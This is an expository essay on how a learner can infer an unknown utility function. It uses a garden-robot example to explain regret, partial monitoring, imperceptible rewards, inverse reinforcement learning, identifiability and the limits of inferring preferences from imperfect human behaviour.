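2. What it sees on that trip is also the same in both worlds, so the chance that it crosses on the next trip is the same too. This continues through all T trips, so the average value of N, written E[N], doesn't depend on c.
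3. If c = 3, every trip by the path is a mistake, and the expected regret is T − E[N].
4. If c = 5, every crossing is a mistake, and the expected regret is E[N].
5. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

A robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip has a regret of exactly T/2 in both worlds, and no policy has a better worst case. If the two values of c are equally likely, every policy has an average regret of T/2, so even the most sophisticated robot does no better on average than one that always turns left.

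*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) uses a version of this example to show how a learner can fail completely by the true standard yet have no regret by its own. The reward is ½ at the start and then 1 or 0 at each step, depending on whether the agent's action suits the hidden world. Suppose the agent replaces the reward it can't see with its own expectation of that reward. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expectation is always ½. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is then 50 for every policy, so every policy has zero regret by this standard. An agent that knew which world it was in would collect 99.5.

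### What a visible loss is worth

Suppose a display shows the robot what both routes would have cost the owner on each trip. If c is fixed and the display is accurate, the robot makes at most one mistake, so its regret is at most 1.

Learning theorists usually study a harsher version, in which an opponent can change the losses in every round to any values between 0 and 1. They measure regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Even then, if the learner sees the losses of all N options, the best policy's worst-case regret over T rounds grows only like √(T log N), according to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012).

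A standard method gives each option a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses add up, then chooses options at random in proportion to their weights. A textbook bound puts its regret at no more than √(T ln N / 2). With two options and 10,000 rounds:

√(10,000 × 0.693 / 2) ≈ 59

Without feedback, the figure is 5,000. Over a million rounds, the figures are about 589 with feedback and 500,000 without. The average gap per round from the best option therefore keeps shrinking for the learner that sees its losses, but stays at half a point for the one that sees nothing.

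Seeing only the loss of the chosen option increases regret surprisingly little. Regret then grows like √(NT), which is about 141 for the same 10,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

### Partial monitoring and the price of information

Most real situations fall between full feedback and no feedback. Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of these cases. It describes a problem with two tables. For each action and possible outcome, the loss table gives the loss and the feedback table gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables, but in each round it sees only the signal, which may not reveal the loss.

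Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate this with a simple spam filter. It can guess, or it can pay a price p to admit that it doesn't know and find out the answer:

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | What the filter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | Nothing useful |
| Mark as not spam | 1 | 0 | Nothing useful |
| Don't know | p | p | Whether it was spam |

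How fast the regret grows depends on p. In the last column below, constants and logarithms are left out:

| Class | Growth of worst-case regret | Spam filter | Size at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | p = 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | p above 0, up to ½ | 100 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | p above ½ | 464 |
| Hopeless | T | No "don't know" option | 10,000 |

If p is below ½, "don't know" is sometimes the best action in its own right. When about half the messages are spam, any guess has an expected loss of about ½, while abstaining loses only 0.3. Information is also most useful to the filter in this case, and abstaining provides it at no extra loss.

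If p is above ½, abstaining always loses more than the better guess, so every look at the truth adds to the loss in that round. A rough calculation shows how fast the total loss grows. If the filter looks k times, at random moments, it loses about k and its estimate of how much of its mail is spam is still off by about 1/√k. Over T rounds, that error adds a loss of about T/√k. The two losses balance when k = T^(2/3), which is about 464 looks for 10,000 messages.

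With no "don't know" option, the filter is in the position of the robot whose owner is away.

These four growth rates are the only ones. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) showed this for almost all problems with two outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes. The remaining cases had involved actions that are never the only best choice but may still be informative, such as abstaining when p is exactly ½.

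A learner doesn't need to know the loss of each action, only the difference in loss between any two actions that compete to be best. The problem is hopeless exactly when, for some such pair, there is no way to assign a number to each combination of action and signal so that, for every outcome, the numbers for the signals the actions would produce add up to that difference. For the spam filter, the difference between marking a message as spam and letting it through is −1 if the message is spam and +1 if it isn't. Assigning −1 to "don't know, and it was spam", +1 to "don't know, and it wasn't", and 0 to everything else gives the right sums. Without the "don't know" action, the signals are the same for both outcomes, so the sum is too, and it can't equal both −1 and +1.

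A problem in the "easy" class may still be hard in practice. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), the classification covers only how regret grows with the number of rounds, and the constants in existing bounds for easy problems can be arbitrarily large. For problems with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how hard a robot should grip, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) lists a full classification as an open question.

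Partial monitoring can represent an unknown utility function, even though the learner knows the loss table, if designers make the owner's wishes part of the outcome. One column of the table is then "the owner has c = 3" and another is "the owner has c = 5", and the learner finds out what she wants by finding out which column is true. To fill in the feedback table, the designers also have to say what each kind of owner would do or say. The theory takes the feedback table as given, but when the utility function is unknown, it is the part that people have most reason to doubt.

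### Rewards that take an experiment to see

The spam filter gets its answer in one step, and its actions don't affect which message comes next. Kosoy's model drops both restrictions. The agent never perceives its reward directly, but it can estimate the reward through an experiment, which may take many steps and may disturb what it is measuring.

She imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. It works machinery in the box with levers and can open a shutter to look in. Opening the shutter makes the machinery lurch and ruins whatever it has made. Mice inside the box also do damage. The agent has to look now and then to learn what its levers do, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time if there are to be any paperclips.

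An agent can also be unable to observe its reward even when it can see everything around it. In Kosoy's example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight, but doesn't know which is heavier until it weighs one of each.

Kosoy proves that an agent can learn to act well in a class of problems like the sorting one. Her algorithm draws a hypothesis about the world at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Then it stops to run the experiment, updates its beliefs, and draws again. Over an effective horizon of T = 1/(1 − γ) steps, her bound on the average loss per step shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1/T. Total regret therefore grows no faster than about T^(2/3), the same rate as in a hard partial monitoring problem, where the learner also has to stop earning reward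 in order to measure it.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and the two-world example shows what happens without the first of them:

- States with different rewards must differ in some way that an experiment could detect. Kosoy contrasts a donor who cares about people in a distant country, whose health somebody can measure, with one who cares about an invisible being whose welfare has no effect on anything.
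- The experiment must finish within some bounded time on average.
- The world must contain no irreversible traps.
- The true world must be among the hypotheses that the agent considers, and the range of reward functions they imply must not be too complex.
- The designers must supply the experiment, along with a rule for turning its result into a reward.

The ban on traps excludes some cases that people care about. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by blocking bullets with its own body. Once destroyed, the robot can't run any more experiments, so its reward afterwards has to be the same in the model whether or not the client survived. Designers could stop requiring a regret guarantee and have the robot maximise expected utility under its initial beliefs. This allows rewards that nobody can ever observe, but those beliefs would then never be tested.

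The requirement that designers supply the experiment matters most for the unknown-utility case. Kosoy's agent lacks knowledge of the world, but its designers have specified what to measure and how to score the result. The sorting robot's designers specified from the start that weight is what matters. The garden robot could be given a scanner that counts broken stems after every trip, but even a perfectly accurate count would yield a value for c only if somebody had already decided how many minutes a stem is worth.

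Kosoy suggests that an experiment could also consist of asking a person a question, which raises the issue of when a machine should ask. Watching what the owner does is easier, and the robot can estimate c from this if it assumes that she always takes the route she prefers. If that assumption is wrong, the robot's predictions may still be correct. A robot that mistakes her habit of going round the bed for a preference will still predict her route correctly every day.

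## Inferring a utility function from observed behaviour

The garden robot's most easily obtained evidence about c is the owner's walks. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from such behaviour. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011), Russell posed the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given the agent's behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

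The problem of inferring a utility function from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Economists took it up in the 1970s as a way to work out utility functions from choices.

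The simplest version assumes that the demonstrator plans perfectly. Real people don't, but the ambiguity in this version would remain even if they did.

### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The idea is that a policy π is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by taking some other action a for one step and then going back to π. Choi and Kim give the derivation:

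1. Let R_π list the reward in each state for the action that π picks, and let T_π be the table of transition probabilities under π. The value of following π from each state is then V = R_π + γT_πV.
2. Solving for V gives V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Taking action a once and then returning to π is worth R_a + γT_aV.
4. So π is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

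R_π − R_a + γ(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π ≥ 0

The first part of the left-hand side is what the agent gains immediately by following π, and the rest is what it gains later by ending up in better states. The observer knows everything here except the rewards, and the condition is linear in them, so a computer can search for solutions efficiently.

There are always too many solutions. If every reward is zero, both sides of the condition are zero and it holds for any policy, because all policies are then equally good. Doubling all the rewards in a solution gives another solution.

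The garden involves only one decision, so when the owner takes the path, the condition reduces to 6 + c ≥ 10. The robot avoids the zero solution only because it already knows that each minute lowers her utility by 1. If each minute instead lowers it by an unknown amount m, her choice implies that 6m + c ≥ 10m, or c ≥ 4m, which m = c = 0 satisfies.

Even if we fix how much utility she loses per minute, the walk shows only that c is at least 4. Watching her for a year would not narrow this range, because a perfect planner would take the path every day whether c was 5 or 20.

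Now suppose the robot moves with her to a garden where crossing takes 6 minutes and the path takes 16. Crossing is better if c is below 10, but the robot can't tell from what it saw in the old garden whether c is below 10. If c = 5, a robot that goes round has a regret of 5, and if c = 20, a robot that crosses has a regret of 10.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell chose the one that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. Choi and Kim describe a version that also caps the rewards and subtracts a penalty for large ones, to favour reward functions that are mostly zero. In the garden, the margin is c − 4. Suppose the cap on c is 20. If the penalty is 0.5 per unit of c, the program maximises 0.5c − 4 and reports c = 20. If the penalty is 1.5 per unit, it maximises −0.5c − 4 and reports c = 4. In the new garden, the robot goes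 round the flowers under the first answer and through them under the second, although the owner's behaviour was the same. The heuristic is a reasonable way to get a single answer, but the programmer is the one choosing among the solutions.

### Potential-based shaping

Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and define

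R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal.

The proof is to add up the agent's discounted rewards. The γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

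Suppose that c = 9, that stepping onto the bed carries a penalty of 3 for the minutes it takes plus 9 for the flowers, and that walking off carries a penalty of 3 for another 3 minutes. For simplicity, we ignore discounting over such a short trip. If Φ is 9 on the bed and 0 elsewhere, the penalty becomes 3 for stepping on and 12 for walking off. The new function applies the flower penalty to the wrong step, but the total is still 15. A robot that learned the new function would behave as well as one that learned the original, even in a new garden.

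### Maximum-entropy inference

A perfect planner reveals which route is better but not by how much. Someone who is slightly inconsistent reveals more, provided that she makes costly choices less often than cheap ones. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes this. In a world without chance events, it takes the probability of a whole course of action τ to be

P(τ) ∝ exp(total reward of τ / λ)

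where λ sets how random the person is. As λ approaches zero, she becomes a perfect planner. The method then picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely.

The name comes from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In the version that Cao and colleagues study, the person maximises her discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices, so she behaves as if she values some variety for its own sake. Her probability of choosing an action in a state is then exp((Q − V)/λ), where Q is the value of the action and V the value of the state, both including the entropy bonus.

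In the garden, the odds of taking the path rather than crossing are exp((c − 4)/λ). If the owner takes the path on 73 of 100 walks, the logarithm of the odds is about 1, so c is about 4 + λ. A robot that assumes λ = 1 infers that c is about 5, and one that assumes λ = 2 infers about 6. Both robots take the path in this garden, but in a garden where the detour costs 5.5 minutes, the first crosses and the second takes the path. The walks alone can't show which robot is right, because an owner with a higher c can leave the same record as one with a lower c if their choices are noisier.

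The same approach can work when the robot never sees the person at all. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot that arrives in a room where Alice has been living. A vase stands intact beside the shortest route to a door. If Alice hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that it should walk around the vase. The algorithm considers everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived and finds the reward function that makes the present state of the room most likely. An intact vase in a far corner is little evidence of Alice's preferences, because it would have survived even if she were indifferent to it. The robot also has to know how the world works to simulate the past.

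### How many reward functions fit

Inferring a person's utility function is harder when her actions have later consequences than when she makes a single choice between two routes, because an observer has to separate what she enjoys now from what she is working towards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A.

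Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open when the observer knows λ, the transition probabilities and the person's entire policy. Choose any function v that gives a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The observer can calculate the first term from behaviour, but behaviour does not constrain v.

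With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers in the reward function undetermined, one for each state, however long the observer watches.

The terms in v look like shaping, but the formula attaches rewards to states and actions, so it has to average v over the next states, using the transition probabilities of the environment where the observation took place. If the robot keeps those rewards and the probabilities change, the terms no longer cancel.

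*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies the same analysis to many kinds of data. It allows the reward to depend on which state comes next, which adds another ambiguity. If an action can lead to two states, raising the reward for reaching one and lowering it for reaching the other doesn't change behaviour, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

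They prove that the full policy of a demonstrator with this kind of randomness determines the reward function up to shaping and such redistribution. A perfect planner's policy determines less, because it fits any reward function with the same best actions in that environment. In the garden example, we can infer only that c ≥ 4 from perfect walks, but we can infer a specific value of c from inconsistent ones.

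### When the ambiguity costs utility

If the robot stays in the environment where it learned, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Apart from degenerate cases such as the zero reward, all the reward functions that fit a perfect planner's policy lead to the same actions there, so the robot can optimise any of them. According to Skalse and colleagues, the same holds for most other kinds of data, but not for error-free comparisons between courses of action, which give the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them.

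Problems arise when the environment changes. Suppose there are stepping stones across the bed, but the owner misses them and lands on the tulips half the time. To her, landing on the tulips is as bad as 6 extra minutes of walking. Crossing takes 6 minutes, so on average it is as bad as a walk of 6 + 3 = 9 minutes, and she crosses rather than spend 10 minutes on the path.

A reward function that reverses these costs, assigning 6 to landing on a stone and 0 to landing on tulips, also gives crossing an average cost of 9, so it fits everything the owner does. After heavy rain the stones are slippery, and anyone who crosses lands on the tulips nine times in ten. The true cost of crossing is now 6 + 5.4 = 11.4, and the owner switches to the path. The robot, using the reversed function, calculates a cost of 6.6 and keeps crossing, with a regret of 1.4 each time.

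Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the average reward that the robot has learned for an action could be any number and still fit the original data. The theorem applies to a wide range of data sources, including behaviour, but it assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. If designers know that rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, though v can still be chosen freely.

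It also describes only what the data guarantee, and a learning algorithm with sensible built-in preferences may do better. Most programmers, for example, would build in the assumption that a trampled tulip is worse than a dry stone. The robot's success after the rain would then come from that assumption, which it could not have tested by watching the owner before the rain.

Cao and colleagues connect the issue to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mispredict their new behaviour. To forecast what they will do, an economist has to know what they want. A robot also has to know what people want to be useful to them in more than one environment.

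### Learning from several environments

A change of environment can also help if the robot can watch the owner afterwards. In the garden where the detour adds 10 minutes, the robot can tell from her first walk whether c is above or below 10.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to identify its reward function. The environments share the same reward function but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Behaviour in each environment leaves one unknown number per state, and both sets of numbers must produce the same rewards. With 100 states and 4 actions, that gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends.

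"Different enough" has a precise meaning. Write w and w̃ for functions on the states, and use a tilde for the second environment. The two environments are value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If it fails, there are potentials, one for each environment, that alter the reward function in the same way. The original and the altered function then both fit everything the observer has seen.

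The equations may also have no solution, meaning that no reward function fits the owner's behaviour in both gardens. In that case, either her wishes changed or the assumed model of how she chooses is wrong. Observing her in only one garden can never reveal this, because every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability fits some reward function.

In practice, two environments that barely differ are of little use because, as Cao and colleagues note, the equations then magnify small errors in the estimated policies. They also treat λ as known in their theorem.

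*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a demonstrator who plans perfectly in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, to which the demonstrator adds a hidden reward that is the same in every task. In the paper's example of an automated car, the reward for parallel parking is easy to write, but a car can park successfully and still box in its neighbours. The hidden reward covers this kind of courtesy. The known reward also sets the scale for the hidden one, so two hidden reward functions lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

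If the robot can choose the tasks, it can run a binary search. Suppose it knows that c lies between 0 and 20, and c is really 9:

| Extra minutes for the detour | What the owner does | What the robot then knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Crosses | c is between 0 and 10 |
| 5 | Goes round | c is between 5 and 10 |
| 7.5 | Goes round | c is between 7.5 and 10 |
| 8.75 | Goes round | c is between 8.75 and 10 |
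| 9.375 | Crosses | c is between 8.75 and 9.375 |

Each new garden halves the range, and eleven would narrow it to less than 0.01. Amin and colleagues show that the robot can search for the hidden reward of every state at once, so the number of tasks grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. This is very efficient, but few owners would be willing to rebuild their garden eleven times to train a robot.

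They therefore also study a robot that must handle whatever tasks it is given, even if an adversary picks them. In each task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person objects and demonstrates the best one. The robot keeps an ellipsoid of possible hidden rewards and plans using the reward at its centre. Each objection rules out half the ellipsoid, and the robot draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what is left.

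With d unknown numbers, the algorithm makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. For ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 when d = 10 and about 14 million when d = 1,000. These are worst cases, and some of the growth may come from the algorithm, since the best lower bound rises only in proportion to d log(1/ε). Still, when an adversary picks the tasks, the number of mistakes grows with d for any method, and each mistake affects someone. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad a mistake can be, so it offers little reassurance if one of them is irreversible.

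The robot may never learn the hidden reward in this setting. If it gets the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes without learning more about c after the first day. It then needs a new demonstration if the path gets longer.

### Adding assumptions to choose one answer

Researchers are still looking for ways to choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Shehab and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to pick one, and that recent work has turned towards learning the whole set.

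Their own work deals with rewards that change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it can arise again at every step. They assume that changes are rare and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping the same reward function for as long as it can explain the behaviour, then starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. A second method looks for reward functions that combine a few features, which are not known in advance.

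Suppose the owner crosses the bed every morning and walks around it every afternoon, when the bees are feeding. Perhaps c rises once, at noon, or perhaps it drifts from hour to hour, staying below 4 in the morning and above 4 in the afternoon. The owner's walks fit both explanations, but the algorithm chooses the first, as most people would.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al. (2026) try to learn what each of several values means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. They represent each value as a reward function and a person's priorities as a weighted sum of those functions. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the second, correlations between the values made the weights harder to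 learn. The same difficulty arises in the garden example if the quickest route also spares the flowers, because the owner then takes it whatever c is.

### Apprenticeship learning

A robot doesn't need to know c if it only has to do as well as the owner in her present garden. Abbeel and Ng (2004) turned this into a method with a performance guarantee in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and crossings. The weights α are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most 1.

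A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted amounts of each feature that it accumulates on average. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the return: V(π) = α · μ(π). Writing E for the expert who gives the demonstrations, it follows that

|V(E) − V(π)| = |α · (μ(E) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖μ(E) − μ(π)‖

where the last expression is the ordinary distance between the two lists of features. If that distance is 0.05, the robot's return is within 0.05 of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

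To find such a policy, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the expert's feature expectations from her demonstrations, once and for all at the start.
2. It looks for the weights under which she beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. It computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection.
4. It stops when no weights give her a margin of more than some small number.

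Choi and Kim note that the method always ends after a finite number of rounds. Its final weights may differ from the expert's, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that it may never recover her reward function.

Unlike the imitation training used for many robot arms, the method counts a robot as successful if it matches the owner's travel time and number of crossings, even if it follows a route she has never taken.

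Driving was one of the first applications. The reference entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it to illustrate trade-offs that are hard to write down, since a person can show the right balance between speed and distance from other cars far more easily than she can put numbers on it. Abbeel, Ng and colleagues later used a human pilot's demonstrations to teach an autonomous helicopter aerobatics, which are also easier to demonstrate than to score.

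The guarantee has two important conditions. The list of features must include everything the expert cares about. If she minds crossings only when the bees are feeding, a robot that matches her total number of crossings may make all of them at that time. The robot must also stay in an environment where she has demonstrated the task, because a longer path changes the number of minutes and crossings it should aim for.

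Above all, the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator. Suppose c really is 5 and the owner takes the path on 73% of her walks. She averages 8.92 minutes and 0.27 crossings per trip, so her average loss is 8.92 + 0.27 × 5 = 10.27. A robot that matches both figures has the same loss, although always taking the path would reduce it to 10. A robot that uses maximum-entropy inference with λ = 1 infers that c = 5, always takes the path and does better than she does, but it has to assume that her crossings were mistakes. If she actually crossed on the days when she was in a hurry, the robot is avoiding crossings that weren't mistakes.

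## The assumptions about human error that the inference needs

To learn c from the owner's walks, the robot needs a human model that specifies which walks to treat as mistakes, and it can't derive that model from the walks alone.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy and environment, so it can predict everything she does.

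Suppose the owner walks round the bed every day. Several pairs fit:

- She plans perfectly and c = 9.
- She reliably picks the worse route and c = 1. Crossing would cost her 7 and the path costs her 10, so she takes the path.
- She goes round out of habit, and c could be anything.

Observing a choice in a new garden can rule out some of these. If the detour took 10 extra minutes, the perfect planner with c = 9 would cross, while the perverse one with c = 1 would still go round.

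New environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when we assume the owner plans perfectly, but they can't rule out that she enjoys both walking and trampling flowers and always picks whatever she enjoys less. If crossing is worth +15 to her and the path +10, she behaves exactly like a perfect planner with c = 9 in every possible garden.

Any reward function fits any policy π, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So behaviour can't rule out any reward function unless we make an assumption about the planner.

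A robot in this position can't limit its losses much either. Let V be the return of its policy under R, and let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest returns any policy could get under R. If R is the true reward function, the robot's regret is V_max − V. If the true function is −R, the worst policy under R is the best one, and the regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one of them is half or more of the largest regret possible under R.

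### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether this would help, measuring the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
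2. Anyone who has the policy can build some absurd pairs with a few more lines of code. One says that the person wants nothing and her planner simply outputs the policy. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. If (p, R) fits, the reversed pair fits too and is about equally simple.
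5. A realistic pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

The fourth step is the most damaging because even if a preference for simplicity somehow led the robot to the realistic pair, it would give the robot no reason to prefer that pair to its opposite. A robot that accepted the opposite pair would cross the bed every time, with a regret of 5 per trip if c = 9.

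The fifth step is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with examples from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it when they hear an argument.

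The theorem also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that encodes the right pair as the single digit 0, but only if they already knew the right pair.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation could establish. The result doesn't show that these assumptions must be elaborate. People routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

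### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is the one behind maximum-entropy inference, that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards, and β measures how reliable the person is. In the garden, this model is the same as the maximum-entropy model, with β = 1/λ. But β can also be negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

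If the owner goes round on 90 of 100 walks, the odds are 9 to 1, so β(c − 4) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and each assumed β gives a different c:

| Assumed β | Inferred c | Route if the detour takes 7 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | Across the bed |
| 1 | 6.2 | Across the bed |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | Path |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | Path |
| −1 | 1.8 | Across the bed |

The robot can estimate β by watching her in a second garden. Suppose the detour there takes 6 extra minutes and she takes it on 77 of 100 walks. The logarithm of the odds is now about 1.2, so lengthening the detour by two minutes lowered it by about 1. That gives β ≈ 0.5 and c ≈ 8.4.

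However, this works only because the robot starts with the assumption that the owner dislikes walking. If the value of a minute of walking is also unknown, the same record fits an owner with β = −0.5 who likes long walks and trampled flowers but tends to choose the option they like less. The assumption that the owner dislikes walking is normative, although few people would object to it.

People also tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose c = 3, but the owner goes round every day out of habit. If c were 3, a robot that assumes β = 1 would expect her to go round only 27% of the time, and ten detours in a row would have a probability of about two in a million. The robot therefore soon becomes almost certain that c is higher than 3. Mindermann and Armstrong note that noisy rationality explains some data on human behaviour better than perfect planning does, but that repeated mistakes of this kind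 lead to wrong inferences.

### When the human model is wrong

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in a 2017 essay, describe three things that an observer can misunderstand about a person besides her wishes:

- Her options. If a locked gate keeps the owner off the flowerbed and the robot doesn't know about the gate, it will conclude that she cares about the flowers.
- Her information. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk.
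- Her plans. Someone who studies every night may be preparing for an exam that the observer never sees.

In a small simulation of procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the program has to infer R, her reward for finishing. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because delay slightly lowers the reward.

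One version of the program assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she finished it on the last day, the program attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started.

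A second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. It inferred this bias and R together, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. But Steinhardt and Evans had to build the possibility of this bias into the program in advance.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a model is right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily score lower. The first model will fail badly if she is offered a shortcut, but data from the first 99 days alone give no reason to reject it.

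Better predictions in new situations wouldn't always help either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it.

Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the human model are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a rule g turns the person's true reward function R* into behaviour, but the algorithm assumes a different rule f. With unlimited data, the algorithm learns some reward function R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R_h always ranks policies in the same order as R*.

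They prove that this happens only when the person behaves as f would predict for some other reward function with the same ranking. Only three kinds of change preserve the ranking: potential-based shaping, redistribution between possible next states, and multiplication by a positive constant.

A wrong noise level is therefore harmless in the garden where the robot watched the owner. Doubling β has the same effect on her behaviour as doubling all her rewards, which doesn't change the ranking, so every positive β in the table puts c above 4, though its value varies widely. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a garden with a longer detour, or for habits and false beliefs. If the owner wrongly thinks that the path takes only 8 minutes, she will go round whenever c is above 2, and a robot that assumes she knows the true time will conclude that c is at least 4.

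In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors. Their distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only when both rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

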